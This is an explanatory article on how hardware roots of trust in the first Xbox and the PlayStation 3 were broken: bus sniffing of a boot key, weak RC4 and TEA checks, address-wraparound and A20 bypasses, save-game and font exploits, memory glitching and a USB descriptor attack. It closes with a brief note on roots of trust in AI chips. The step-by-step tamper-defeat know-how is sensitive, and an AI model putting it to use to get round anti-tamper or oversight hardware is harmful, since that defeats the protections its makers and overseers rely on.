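# Broken hardware roots of trust in game consoles and trusted computing

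## What a hardware root of trust does and whom it must withstand

A hardware root of trust is the code and keys that a manufacturer permanently stores in a chip, and every later security check in the device depends on them. It lets the manufacturer decide which software the device runs, even after someone buys it. Phones, game consoles and personal computers all contain some version of it. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, for instance, uses the term for read-only code, written into the chip at the factory, that the processor runs before anything else.

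A console's root of trust is unusual in that it must withstand the person who bought the device. Microsoft's Tony Chen explained in a 2019 talk that PC security protects the owner from outsiders, whereas on an Xbox the owner is the threat, according to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019). The owner can open the case, solder wires to the board and swap the memory chips. If an attempt fails, they can switch the console off and try again as many times as they like, and if they ruin it, they can buy another.

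*Breaking Up Is Hard To Do* (Schneier and Shostack, 1999) described this position before the first Xbox existed. It analysed smart cards, some of which hold data that the cardholder must not read or change. For example, if a payment card stores its own balance, a holder who could alter the balance could create money. The paper pointed out that such an attacker has the card "on his own terms", can run any experiment on it in a laboratory, and can destroy cards to learn how they work. When hackers extracted keys from Sony's PlayStation 5, Schneier (2021) wrote in *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5* that the same lessons applied.

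In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) said that the Xbox One could trust nothing it read from flash memory, the hard drive or even working memory. Microsoft's designers trusted only the processor, because its features were so small that altering them would cost too much. That protection depends on the attacker's budget, because invasive methods can get past almost any defence if the attacker will pay for a chipmaker's tools, as 3mdeb noted. Microsoft's stated aim was to make a hack cost more than ten games, or about $600.

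### What consoles checked before they checked code

The earliest consoles had no lock, so the Atari 2600 of 1977 ran any cartridge that fitted. Prado explains in *Breaking the console* that Nintendo's NES of 1985 had a chip in the console and an identical one in every licensed cartridge. The two chips ran the same program in step. If their outputs diverged, the console reset itself once a second, but it never examined the game itself.

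Sony's first PlayStation (1994) checked each disc for a region code, carried by a wobble in the groove that ordinary CD burners could not reproduce. *Stratégies de défense et d'attaque* (Benadjila and Renard, 2015), a study from the French state's cybersecurity agency, describes how attackers bypassed this check with a modchip, a small circuit added to defeat a console's checks. The modchip sent the expected code to the electronics behind the disc sensor, and the console ran whatever the disc contained. Sony could not repair consoles already sold because their system software was in read-only memory, so it added modchip detection to new games, which attackers also defeated.

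The next step was to check the code itself, and the first Xbox, released in 2001, was among the earliest major home consoles to do so.

### From power-on to game

When a processor powers on, it fetches its first instruction from a fixed address. In a console with a root of trust, that address leads to the boot ROM, code that is written into the silicon at manufacture and cannot be changed afterwards. The boot ROM prepares the hardware, copies a larger second loader from flash memory, checks it and jumps to it. The second loader copies, checks and starts the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel checks each game or other program before starting it.

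In the last steps of the first Xbox's boot process, according to xboxdevwiki's *Boot Process*, the kernel unlocked the hard disk and looked for a valid game disc. If it found one, it started the game. Otherwise it started the Dashboard, the console's menu program. If a signature was wrong, the console showed an error screen and halted.

In a chain of trust, each program checks the next before running it. Andrew Huang, who took the first Xbox apart as a student at MIT, called the hardware that starts the chain a "seed of trust" (Huang (2002), in *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*). The later Xbox One makes each key available only during the stage that needs it. A chip can also send a remote party a signed statement of what software it has started (attestation), or unlock stored data only for approved software (sealed storage).

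The second loader allowed Microsoft to update the operating system, as Witchel explains in *Security*, a university lecture on the Xbox. Microsoft could not change the boot ROM, so if the ROM had contained a fingerprint of the whole operating system, Microsoft could never have changed the operating system either. Instead, the ROM has to recognise only a small loader that stays the same, and the loader has room for a method of checking that allows updates.

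The chain establishes only how the machine started. A signed program can still contain a bug that lets an attacker take it over while it runs. Prado recounts how hackers did this on Nintendo's Wii with a genuine copy of *The Legend of Zelda: Twilight Princess*. They altered a saved game to give the hero's horse an overlong name, which overflowed the space reserved for it and caused the console to execute their code.

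### Hashes, encryption and signatures

A hash is a short number of fixed length that a program computes from any amount of data. With a good hash function, changing a single bit of the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct other data with the same hash. For example, a boot ROM that contains the hash of the second loader will detect a change to even one instruction in that loader. The hash must be stored where an attacker can't change it, because if it sits in flash next to the code, the attacker can replace both.

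Symmetric encryption uses the same key to scramble and unscramble data. For example, the maker stores the kernel in encrypted form, and the console decrypts it at start-up. The weakness is that every console must then contain the key. Huang concluded that "if you ship your secrets in your hardware", users will eventually know them, and perhaps quickly.

A public-key signature uses two different keys. The maker keeps a private signing key and puts only the matching public key in the device. Example: Microsoft signs a game, and every Xbox can verify the signature but none can produce one. In RSA, the scheme the first Xbox used for games, the public key is a pair of numbers *n* and *e*, and the private key is a number *d*. Leaving out some formatting, the maker takes the hash *H* of the game and computes the signature

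*s* = *H*^*d* mod *n*

The console hashes the game, computes *s*^*e* mod *n* (the remainder after dividing *s*^*e* by *n*), and runs the game only if the two numbers match. An owner who extracts *n* and *e* from the console still can't sign games, because computing *d* from them is infeasible at the sizes in use. Huang's 2002 conference slides of the same title describe this comparison and an obvious way to defeat it, which is to modify the kernel that performs it. Something beneath the kernel must therefore check the kernel.

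Encryption and signatures are easy to confuse, but encryption only keeps people from reading code. It does not show that the code is unaltered. Many ciphers combine each byte of the plain text *p* with a byte of a secret stream *k* using bitwise XOR, so the stored byte is *c* = *p* ⊕ *k*. If an attacker changes *c* to *c* ⊕ *x*, the console decrypts it to *p* ⊕ *x*, so he can flip whichever bits he chooses without learning the key. Suppose he correctly guesses that a byte of the code is 0x74, which means "jump if equal" on Intel processors. If he XORs the stored byte with 0x9F, the console will decrypt it to 0xEB, "jump always", and the program will jump whatever the result of the test. Other ciphers turn the text after a change into garbage, which makes precise tampering harder, but the console still needs a separate check to detect the garbage.

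### Fuses and revocation

A fuse is a bit in a chip that the maker or the console can set once and nobody can reset. The Xbox 360's processor has 768 of them, according to *Understanding the Xbox 360's Fusesets*, a page on the hobbyist wiki Free60. Some hold a key unique to that console. Others count system updates, with room for about 80.

Counting blown fuses allows revocation, the withdrawal of approval from software that the maker once signed. Suppose Microsoft signs version 5 of the system software, finds a hole in it and issues version 6. The signature on version 5 is still valid, so an owner who wants to use the hole can reinstall version 5. If the update to version 6 also blows a fuse, the start-up code can compare the number of blown fuses with the number recorded in the software and halt if they differ.

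A maker can also keep a list of forbidden programs, but adding a program to the list breaks any product already sold that needs it. *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005) describes how this limited Microsoft on the first Xbox. Hackers, including Steil, found an error in the way the Dashboard handled fonts. Microsoft fixed the Dashboard, but owners copied the old one back. Microsoft then had the kernel block the old Dashboard, and owners used a second Microsoft program with the same error. When Microsoft blocked that too, they turned to a third, an updater on the disc of every game with online play. Those games ran the updater each time they started, so Microsoft could not block it without breaking games that customers had paid for.

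### Why the first code cannot change, and what that costs

An earlier program verifies each program in the chain except the boot ROM, which runs first. If the owner could rewrite the boot ROM, he could delete its check and control everything that runs after it. He must also be unable to substitute another chip for it. The first PlayStation had its boot ROM in a separate chip, on the same wires as an expansion port at the back. Benadjila and Renard describe a cheating accessory, the Action Replay, that plugged into this port, took the boot ROM's place and supplied its own start-up code. Sony responded by removing the port from later models. Consoles with a true root of trust put the boot ROM inside a larger chip, where no accessory can replace it.

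The same property makes an error in the boot ROM permanent. The maker can correct the design for future chips, but a software update can't fix the ones already sold. A flaw in the Nintendo Switch's boot ROM left millions of consoles permanently vulnerable, as Prado notes, and Nintendo could fix it only in later hardware.

A tiny boot ROM has fewer places for mistakes, but it may lack the room for a proper check. The first Xbox's had 512 bytes, and Huang doubted that public-key verification could fit there alongside the ROM's other tasks. A small ROM is also still exposed to physical interference. An attacker can try glitching, which means disturbing a chip's voltage, clock or reset line so that it skips an instruction, and even faultless code is vulnerable to that.

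### What an attacker can gain

Successful attacks differ enormously in how much the attacker gains, which headlines about a "hacked" console tend to obscure. At minimum, the attacker gains control of the one device he worked on. This may take weeks of work with a soldering iron, and if the key he extracts is unique to that console, it won't unlock any others.

A class break is an attack that, once found, defeats every device of the same type with little further effort. Schneier, in *Class Breaks*, compares two kinds of door lock. Someone who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door, but someone who finds a design flaw in a hotel's electronic locks can make a card that opens all of them, and can publish the method for people with no skill to use. The first Xbox was vulnerable to a class break because every unit contained the same secret key, so that, as Huang put it, one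 extraction served for all boxes. A break is best judged by the money and effort needed to repeat it, which vary even among class breaks. A modchip design works on every console of a model, but someone still has to buy and fit each chip, whereas a file that anyone can load from a memory stick takes the next user almost no money or effort.

An attacker who obtains the maker's signing key can sign his own software, and the console will run it even though every check works as designed. This happened to Sony with the PlayStation 3. Fixing the problem is hard because a maker that stops accepting the key also rejects all the legitimate games signed with it, unless it finds another way to recognise them.

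### Why the makers wanted the lock

The lock on the Xbox protected Microsoft's business model of selling the console at a loss and making the money back on games. Huang estimated in 2002 that Microsoft lost $100 to $200 on each console, earned about $7 on each game from another publisher, and earned three or four times that on each of its own. He calculated that a buyer had to purchase about 20 games before Microsoft broke even. That looks pessimistic, since his margins and his assumption that one Microsoft game sold for every two from other publishers give roughly 7 to 17. Microsoft therefore lost money on customers who bought the console to use as a cheap PC or to play copied games.

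Sources disagree about whether makers still sell consoles below cost. Benadjila and Renard wrote in 2015 that they generally no longer did, while 3mdeb wrote in 2019 that they did. Makers' motive for securing consoles hardly depends on the answer, since their profit comes from games and from the licences that developers pay for. Online play added another motive, because owners of modified consoles can cheat and spoil a service that other people pay for.

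Microsoft used the same protection against copied games, unlicensed software and other operating systems. Steil thought this was a mistake because it united people who had little else in common. Pirates wanted free games, hobbyists wanted to run their own programs, and others wanted Linux. Sony officially supported Linux on the PlayStation 2, and he believed this delayed a successful attack because people who wanted Linux had no reason to attack the console. By 2015, Benadjila and Renard saw the console makers' main opponents as hobbyists of this kind, who were highly skilled and often motivated by the challenge.

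A $600 threshold makes sense against people who want free games, but less so against someone who wants the secret for its own sake. People concerned with AI now study this record because some proposals would have AI chips report on, limit or license their own use. Such a chip might have to resist a company or state that holds it. AI accelerator designs already include roots of trust, as dotmagazine's *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026) describes, so the consoles' history is relevant to existing hardware.

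## The first Xbox: a secret key on a readable bus

Microsoft built its first console in under two years, largely from PC parts. The Xbox went on sale in November 2001 with a 733 MHz Intel processor, 64 MB of memory, an ordinary hard disk and a cut-down Windows 2000. The parts had features that PC makers had kept for compatibility since the 1970s and 1980s, and attackers used some of those features to get past the console's security.

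### 512 bytes in the Southbridge

The Xbox's processor fetches its first instruction from near the top of its address space, where a PC keeps its start-up code in flash memory. An Xbox owner could rewrite or replace the flash chip, or override it with an external chip on a slow bus. Microsoft's factory used this bus to program blank flash chips after fitting them, which was cheaper than buying them already programmed. The connection still worked when the consoles shipped. Microsoft therefore covered the top 512 bytes of the address space with a hidden boot ROM, so that the processor would start there.

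The safest place for the ROM was inside the processor, but a custom processor would have cost far more than a standard one. Nvidia was already making a custom Southbridge, the chip that connects the disks, USB ports and flash memory to the rest of the machine, so Microsoft put the ROM there. The code and its secret key then had to travel over the board to reach the processor, first over HyperTransport, a fast bus between the Southbridge and the graphics and memory chip. According to Steil, a former Microsoft employee confirmed that the developers thought nobody could read that bus.

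ROM inside a large chip is expensive, so Microsoft allowed only 512 bytes. In *The Hidden Boot Code of the Xbox*, Steil worked out how Microsoft used them. Setting up the processor took about 145 bytes, decryption about 150 including the key, and an interpreter about 175. That left roughly 40 bytes for checking whether the decrypted program was genuine.

The console needed the interpreter partly because of cheap memory chips. Microsoft accepted chips from Samsung that did not all run reliably at their rated speed, so the console had to test its memory at each start, slow it down if the test failed, and test again. The instructions for this and the other hardware set-up took about 3,000 bytes. Microsoft stored them in flash as commands in a small language of its own and put only the interpreter in the ROM. Hackers later called the commands xcodes. Microsoft did not encrypt them because the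 ROM had no space to decrypt them. The ROM did not check them either, because a fixed hash would have stopped Microsoft from changing them when the hardware changed.

Because unchecked commands from flash are dangerous, the interpreter blocked any that would read the ROM's own addresses or switch the ROM off. After the set-up commands had run, the ROM decrypted the 24 KB second loader with RC4, a compact cipher, and compared a four-byte value in it with a constant. People usually call this value the last four bytes, though it begins 28 bytes before the end. If the value matched, the processor jumped to the loader.

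If it did not match, the console had to stop without leaving the ROM exposed to someone with probes. The processor had to switch the ROM off before halting, but the halt instruction was in the ROM and would disappear with it. The designers therefore put the switch-off in the last instruction of the address space. The processor would then run past the end of memory, which they expected to crash it.

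### Three weeks and a $50 board

Huang began by removing the flash chip and copying its contents, which he posted on his website until a Microsoft lawyer called him. The top 512 bytes held plausible start-up code, but its decryption routine produced only noise when applied to the rest of the flash. The Xbox still started after he overwrote that code, so the processor was evidently fetching its first instructions from somewhere else.

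Huang thought the useless code was a decoy that Microsoft had planted. Steil says it was an old version of the boot ROM that the build tools had included by accident. An accident seems more likely, because the code helped Huang, who later used it as a template for piecing the real ROM together.

Huang's memo of May 2002 describes the ways he considered reading the hidden ROM. Stripping the Southbridge layer by layer required an electron microscope. The processor had a debugging port, but Microsoft had disabled it with a connection underneath the chip, and a socket for a removed processor would have cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. The memory bus had 128 data lines, and tapping it would have taken four adapters at about $600 each. Tapping the HyperTransport bus required only ten signals, which ran in straight lines across the board, and some were labelled. Commercial HyperTransport analysers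 started at about $25,000, so Huang built his own.

He designed a small circuit board whose edge matched the spacing of the bus lines, soldered it on, and fed the signals into a programmable chip on a board from his doctoral work. The recording contained data but no addresses, so he couldn't tell which bytes were the key. He tried each run of 16 bytes as the key until the decrypted output no longer looked random.

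The work took three weeks of spare time, including five days waiting for the boards, which cost about $50 each. That price excludes the programmable chip he already had, though a suitable one also cost only about $50. It also excludes the skill needed to use the chip, and Steil stresses the resources of MIT's hardware laboratory. Even so, a graduate student could get past the supposed barrier, the speed of the bus, for far less than the price of a professional analyser.

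Publishing the result was harder in some ways. Huang recalled in *Hacking the Xbox* that MIT's lawyers disowned the work. His laboratory's faculty defied the lawyers and issued the work as an official memo. Microsoft reached a civil understanding with him.

The debugging port, which Huang had rejected, would have worked too. In 2023 the security company RET2 used it to read out the same 512 bytes. RET2 fitted a custom circuit board under the processor, at $20 for a batch of five, and attached a second-hand debugger. Such debuggers had cost at least $9,000 new but now sold for $25 to $75. By then the secret had no commercial value, but the attack had become much cheaper without any change to the chip.

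### A check that tested four bytes

After Huang published his findings, other people noticed that the ROM's test of the second loader did almost nothing. The loader was encrypted with RC4, which XORs each byte with a secret stream. The code reconstructed by xboxdevwiki shows that this stream depends only on the key, so changing one stored byte changes only the corresponding decrypted byte.

Suppose two early bytes of the loader are 74 05 and the four bytes the ROM tests are 4A 79 54 78, the constant the real console used. The key stream here is invented.

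| | Early | Early | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine code | 74 | 05 | 4A | 79 | 54 | 78 |
| Key stream | 3C | A1 | D2 | 88 | 1B | 64 |
| Stored in flash | 48 | A4 | 98 | F1 | 4F | 1C |
| Flash after tampering | **D7** | A4 | 98 | F1 | 4F | 1C |
| Decrypted result | **EB** | 05 | 4A | 79 | 54 | 78 |

The attacker has changed 48 to D7, which makes the jump unconditional. The four tested bytes still have the expected values, so the ROM runs the altered loader.

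The designers seem to have thought that an error anywhere would spread to the end of the program, where a short test would catch it. Some ways of using a cipher do spread errors like this, because they use earlier data to decrypt later data. Steil believed that Microsoft had first used a different cipher, RC5, with this kind of feedback, and had then switched to RC4 without realizing that the feedback was gone. That history is uncertain, because Huang described the leftover code in flash as a modified RC4. Huang made the same mistake about RC4 in his conference slides of August 2002, where he wrote that altering the ciphertext will corrupt everything after it.

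The weak test made the loss of the key much worse. If the ROM had held a sound hash of the second loader, people with the key could have read the loader but not changed it. Instead, they could write their own loader, put the expected four bytes near the end, encrypt it and start any Xbox with it. Modchip makers did roughly this, patching Microsoft's code so that the console accepted copied and unsigned games. Their early chips needed 31 soldered wires. Later chips used the factory's programming connection and needed nine. Some companies then replaced the solder with spring-loaded pins, so an owner could fit the chip in minutes.

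### Getting in without the key

The Xbox Linux Project, to which Steil belonged, wanted replacement start-up software that it could distribute openly. Its developers were uneasy about putting Microsoft's secret key in open-source code, so they looked for an attack that avoided encryption. Hackers found several, all of which relied on PC hardware behavior that Microsoft's designers had overlooked.

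One came from a hacker who called himself visor. He doubted that the processor would crash when it ran past the top of memory. On an Intel processor, the address counter instead rolls over from its highest value to zero, and the processor carries on from there. Address zero is in ordinary working memory, and the unchecked set-up commands could write to it. Visor used them to place a jump there, then deliberately made the loader fail its test. The ROM switched itself off as designed, the address counter rolled over to zero, and the jump sent the processor into his own code in flash.

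AMD's processors do stop at that point, and Microsoft's early prototypes used AMD processors. Intel won the contract late with a lower price, and apparently nobody repeated the test on the new chip. xboxdevwiki's *Exploits* gives the same explanation. The Intel processors' behaviour dates from the 1970s, when some computer makers wanted their start-up code at the bottom of memory and needed the processor to continue past the top of memory to reach it.

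The MIST bypass got around the interpreter's check for commands that would switch off the ROM. The interpreter compared the address in each command with the exact address of the switch. But the hardware ignored seven bits of that address, so 128 addresses reached the same switch and the interpreter blocked only one. An attacker could use another to switch off the ROM while the processor was still running it, and the processor would continue into the flash memory that the ROM had covered. Steil's group also found that it could send the forbidden command one byte at a time, which the interpreter did not check. Steil remarked that the faulty check had helped the hackers by revealing which attack Microsoft feared.

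The third bypass used a single wire to ground a pin on the processor. Intel's 8086 processor of the 1970s could address 1 MB of memory, and any higher address wrapped round to the bottom. Some programs relied on this, so when IBM moved to a processor with more memory in 1984, it added a switch that imitated the wrapping by forcing one address line, A20, to zero. Intel later moved the switch into its processors, and the Xbox's processor still had a pin for it. Grounding that pin made the processor fetch its first instruction from an address exactly 1 MB too low. The hidden ROM covered only the top 512 bytes, while copies of the flash memory filled the surrounding 16 MB, so the processor started directly in flash. The ROM also remained switched on, so the attacker's code could copy it out.

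### New chips, a new key and the wrong hash

Microsoft responded quickly to Huang's work. It had thousands of finished Southbridge chips scrapped and, in August 2002, began making a revised console that hackers called version 1.1. Steil's slides quote a message, evidently from Nvidia, announcing an inventory write-off for chips that became obsolete when Microsoft changed its security code "by way of the MIT hacker".

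The new ROM had a new RC4 key and added a hash. *Use of hashing in a secure boot loader* (2003), a Microsoft patent by Morais, Lange and colleagues, sets out the plan. The boot ROM hashes a small loader that never changes and compares the result with a stored value. The loader then uses a public key it contains to check a signature over nearly everything else in the flash. The European Patent Office's record of the patent dates the original application to 7 June 2002, twelve days after the date on Huang's memo. By Steil's account, though, Huang had read the ROM around Christmas.

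This design was much better. Someone who extracted the new key could learn how the loader worked but could not alter it, provided that the hash was sound. The patent recommends SHA-1, a standard hash function of the time. xboxdevwiki's *MCPX ROM* records that the chip Microsoft shipped instead used a cipher, the Tiny Encryption Algorithm (TEA), presumably mainly because it was small enough to fit on the chip.

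Designers can turn a cipher into a hash by feeding the data in where the key normally goes. In the usual arrangement, named after Davies and Meyer, the program updates a running hash *H* with each block of data *M* by computing

*H*_new = *E*_*M*(*H*) ⊕ *H*

where *E*_*M* means encryption with *M* as the key. An attacker who wants to change the program without changing the hash therefore needs two keys that encrypt identically. For most ciphers this is not a serious worry, since nobody can exploit such a pair in ordinary encryption. For a hash it is fatal.

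Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner (1996), in *Key-Schedule Cryptanalysis of IDEA, G-DES, GOST, SAFER, and Triple-DES*, had shown that TEA has such keys. Its 128-bit key consists of four 32-bit words, *K*₀ to *K*₃. Half of its rounds use the first two words, in the function

*F*(*z*) = ((*z* ≪ 4) + *K*₀) ⊕ (*z* + *C*) ⊕ ((*z* ≫ 5) + *K*₁)

Here *z* is half of the block being encrypted, *C* is a constant for the round, the arrows shift bits left and right, and the additions keep only the lowest 32 bits. Flipping the top bit of *K*₀ changes only the top bit of the first bracket, because any carry beyond it is discarded. Flipping the top bit of *K*₁ does the same to the last bracket. When both are flipped, the changes cancel in the XOR, so *F* gives the same result for every *z*. The same holds for *K*₂ and *K*₃ in the other rounds. Every TEA key therefore has three equivalent keys, and every 16-byte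 block of Microsoft's loader had three altered versions with the same hash.

Steil's 2005 paper wrongly says that the hash stays the same if one flips bits 16 and 31 of a single 32-bit word. Both changes would then fall in the same bracket, with nothing in the other bracket to cancel them. The weakness requires flipping the top bits of two neighbouring words, as in the attack that xboxdevwiki describes. The loader started with a jump to another part of flash. Flipping one top bit moved the destination by 8 MB, past the end of the address space and round into working memory, where the set-up commands could already have placed the attacker's code. The matching flip fell in bytes that the jump skipped. Steil's slides of December 2005 reproduce the correct passage from Kelsey and colleagues, so he probably misremembered it in the paper. The error doesn't affect his conclusion that TEA was useless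 here.

The Xbox Linux Project used the A20 pin to read the new ROM within two weeks of the revised console's appearance. Microsoft had stopped the MIST attack by making the machine crash if the processor touched the top 512 bytes with the ROM off, but visor's bypass still worked. Steil inferred that Microsoft had finished the revision before visor's discovery came out, and said it should have waited two months and audited the code. *Xbox Security* (Schneier, 2005) summed up the boot ROM as "Lots of kindergarten security mistakes." Microsoft did not replace the chip again.

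### Saved games and fonts

Attacks on the boot ROM still required an owner to open the console. The next group of attacks targeted the other end of the chain of trust, where the kernel checked each game's RSA signature. Some people tried to guess Microsoft's 2048-bit signing key by brute force, which was hopeless. The Linux project found no fault in the signature code, but it noticed that games also read data that no signature effectively protected.

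The memory units that held players' saved games were ordinary USB storage with an unusual plug. The console required a signature on each saved game, but the key for making it was inside the game, where hackers could find it. In several titles, including *007: Agent Under Fire* and *MechAssault*, hackers could run their own code by putting an overlong string, such as a player's name, in a saved game, as on the Wii. Xbox games ran with full kernel privileges, probably for a small gain in speed, so this code controlled the whole console. On most computers it would have had only the limited privileges of an ordinary program.

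The project had this working in January 2003. It offered to keep quiet if Microsoft provided a way to run Linux, got no answer, and published in July. By then it was looking for a way to spare owners from loading a game every time. It found one in the Dashboard, which checked hashes of its sound and graphics files but not of its two font files. The font code had an arithmetic error that a malicious font could exploit. An owner could install the malicious fonts without opening the case, by loading a doctored saved game once. From then on, the Dashboard ran the project's code at each start, and the menu entry for Xbox Live became one for Linux.

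Steil counted five weaknesses behind this attack:

- a boot process that let hackers study the games
- careless handling of saved games
- games with kernel powers
- unchecked fonts
- the error in the font code

Fixing any one of these flaws would have prevented the attack. Microsoft fixed the font code, but owners could use a saved game to reinstall an old program, and Microsoft's attempts to block those programs failed because of the updater on its online games' discs, as described earlier. Checking every program for the same font code at the start would have spared Microsoft some embarrassment but not solved the problem, because it could correct the updater on new discs but not on the discs people already owned.

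### Cost, haste and design

Steil listed 17 kinds of mistake and put trading security for money at the top. Cost explains why the ROM was in the Southbridge and held only 512 bytes, why the console used cheap memory that needed so many set-up commands, why it had the factory connection that modchips used, and why the chips were not scrapped a second time. Haste explains the untested change from AMD to Intel, the old code left in flash, and a revision that removed one bypass and left two. Other faults would have remained even with more money and time. The designers relied on keeping a key secret inside millions of identical machines, expected encryption to detect tampering, and let a program check all but two of its data files.

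Steil also blamed ignorance, writing that the engineers knew nothing about cryptography and that interns had worked on the system. The patent casts some doubt on this. Its five inventors named a proper hash function and wrote that the boot code would be safer inside the processor, so somebody at Microsoft understood the problem by June 2002. But the chip held only 512 bytes of boot code and was outside the processor. One inventor, Ling Tony Chen, is apparently the Tony Chen who later described the Xbox One's defences.

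Steil thought that one more revision of the Southbridge, with a sound hash and visor's bypass closed, would have made modchips "virtually impossible", which looks too optimistic. His own A20 trick would still have worked unless the revision fixed that too. Huang had also described an attack on the bus itself, in which precisely timed pulses replace the processor's first instruction as it travels from the Southbridge. Even a faultless ROM could not have prevented this, because the processor would never have received the ROM's first instruction.

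Steil drew from the Xbox the general rule that security is either effective or it isn't, so a cheaper compromise wastes the money spent on it. In his 2002 slides, Huang argued instead that Microsoft's aim was commercial, and that an economic or legal barrier was enough if it kept customers buying games.

Steil's rule fits the secret key well. One extraction worked for every console, so it made little difference to Microsoft whether Huang had spent $50 or $50,000. The rule also fits version 1.1, where closing MIST achieved nothing while visor's method still worked. It fits less well with what each later owner had to do. Soldering 31 wires puts off more people than pressing on a board with spring-loaded pins, and Microsoft's losses depended on how many owners modified their consoles. Steil wrote that obstacles never slow hackers down significantly, yet his project disguised the code of its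 own exploits to delay people who wanted to copy games, and he thought Microsoft was lucky that it had.

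## PlayStation 3: a signing key computed from Sony's own signatures

Sony released the PlayStation 3 in 2006 and avoided most of the first Xbox's mistakes. The boot ROM was inside the processor, every console had a key of its own, and games ran without kernel privileges. Hackers nevertheless calculated Sony's private signing keys from the signatures on its software. They had never obtained Microsoft's private signing keys for the first Xbox.

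### The isolated core and its loaders

Sony, Toshiba and IBM jointly designed the console's Cell processor. It had one main core and eight small auxiliary cores, each with 256 KB of its own memory. The main core could normally read an auxiliary core's memory and watch every step of its work, but isolation mode prevented this. In that mode, the hardware loaded an encrypted program into the auxiliary core, decrypted and verified it, switched off the debugging functions and closed all but 8 KB of the memory to the main core. The main core could pass data only through that 8 KB.

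The Cell processor's designers wanted programs and data to stay secure even if an attacker took over the operating system or the hypervisor, as Shimizu wrote in *Cell Broadband Engine Security Architecture*. A hypervisor is a program that runs beneath the operating system and controls which memory it can use. According to IBM's *Cell Broadband Engine processor vault security architecture*, the chip could also authenticate a program at any time while the machine was running, so a maker did not have to rely only on checks at power-on.

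Sony used isolation mode for the loaders that decrypted and checked its software. The hypervisor, the kernel and the games ran on the main core, at three levels of privilege. At start-up, the boot ROM used the console's own key to decrypt a program called bootldr, which started another called lv0. Lv0 prepared the main core and loaded metldr into an isolated core. Metldr then decrypted and started the remaining loaders, including one each for the hypervisor, the kernel and games.

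The hacker group fail0verflow, which had earlier broken into Nintendo's Wii, presented its analysis of this chain in December 2010 at the Chaos Communication Congress in Berlin. The slides, *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), show which links Sony could update and which it could revoke by putting old versions on a list of forbidden programs. The version below omits two entries for smaller security modules.

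| Program | Runs on | Job | Sony could update it | Sony could revoke old versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bootldr | isolated core | starts lv0 | no | no |
| lv0 | main core | prepares the main core | yes | no |
| metldr | isolated core | starts the other loaders | no | no |
| lv1ldr | isolated core | decrypts the hypervisor | yes | no |
| lv1 | main core | hypervisor | yes | no |
| lv2ldr | isolated core | decrypts the kernel | yes | no |
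| lv2 | main core | kernel | yes | yes |
| appldr | isolated core | decrypts games | yes | yes |
| games | main core | | yes | yes |

Sony could not replace bootldr and metldr, even though they were in rewritable flash memory, because each console's copies were encrypted with a key that only its own processor held. A flaw in either was therefore as permanent as a flaw in the boot ROM.

Sony packaged every program in its own encrypted file format. A key in the loader decrypted the start of the file, which contained a second key unique to that file. The second key decrypted the rest of the header, which held the signature, a set of hashes and the keys for decrypting the code. Someone who copied the file but didn't have the loader's key couldn't read the code or the signature.

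The hard disk had weaker protection. Sony encrypted every sector with the same key and the same starting value, and stored no hashes. Hackers could therefore make the console decrypt the disk for them. They copied a film onto it, noted which sectors had changed, and overwrote those with encrypted sectors from elsewhere on the disk. When they read the film back, the console returned the substituted sectors decrypted.

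### The Linux option and the memory glitch

Early PlayStation 3s had a menu entry called Install Other OS, which let owners run Linux. The hypervisor blocked Linux from using some of the hardware, including the 3D graphics. Sony left the option out of the slimmer model it launched in September 2009, and fail0verflow's members believed this drew hackers to a console they had mostly ignored.

George Hotz, known online as geohot, attacked the hypervisor in January 2010. He ran Linux on an older console and used fault injection on the memory bus. He targeted the page table, which records the memory an operating system can use. The hypervisor added an entry to this table when Linux requested memory and deleted the entry when Linux released it.

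Hotz disturbed the bus just as the hypervisor was removing Linux's access to a piece of memory, so the change never took effect. The hypervisor now treated that memory as free, but Linux could still write to it. Hotz then asked the hypervisor to create new page tables, and with luck it put one there. Linux could now edit its own permissions, so Hotz gave it access to the hypervisor's memory and took control of the hypervisor.

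The cryptographer Nate Lawson considered the attack clever and hard to defend against, according to Threatpost's *Inside the PlayStation 3 Exploit*. The group fail0verflow thought it had little practical use, according to the transcript of its talk *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010). The attack needed awkward hardware and often failed, and nobody knew what to do with the copy of the hypervisor it yielded.

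Sony nevertheless responded on 28 March 2010 by announcing, in PlayStation Blog's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010), that its next update would disable Install Other OS "due to security concerns". Owners could refuse the update, but they would then lose online play and be unable to play new games or Blu-ray films that required it. If they installed it, they would lose access to any data stored under Linux that they had not backed up. One reader replied with a message from a Sony address, dated August 2009, which promised that the feature would "not be disabled in future firmware releases".

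The update removed the easiest way to run the kind of code Hotz's attack needed, but it left the memory bus unchanged. PS3 Developer wiki's *Vulnerabilities* credits a developer known as Kafuu or aomsin2526 with repeating the glitch in 2025 on the last model of the console, running recent firmware. It lists the flaw as unpatchable because the fault is in the hardware.

### A USB stick that gave two different lengths

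PSJailbreak, a USB dongle that appeared in August 2010, let an owner run unapproved code in the kernel without soldering or Linux. Other people soon copied it.

The PSJailbreak dongle imitated a hub with several USB devices attached. A USB device describes itself in a block of data that includes the block's length. The console read the first few bytes to learn the length, then read the whole block. The dongle gave a normal length the first time and zero the second time, so the kernel stored nothing but still processed the memory where the block should have been.

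That memory contained bytes left over from an earlier fake device, and the kernel read them as a length of more than 12,000 bytes. It moved that far ahead, past the end of its buffer, and overwrote a pointer to code that it would run when another device was disconnected. The dongle then simulated unplugging that device, and the kernel ran the attacker's code.

This gave the attackers control of only the kernel, not the hypervisor or the isolated core, but owners could now copy games to the hard disk and play them from there. IBM had built that type of hypervisor to let several operating systems share a machine. When the kernel requested that some memory be made executable, the hypervisor allowed it without checking whether Sony had signed the code there. The Xbox 360's hypervisor did make that check. One of fail0verflow's speakers estimated that attackers had broken 20% of the security and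 gained 100% of what Sony wanted to prevent. The secrets in the isolated core remained protected, as Shimizu had said they would, but the software that controlled whether a copied game could run was outside that core.

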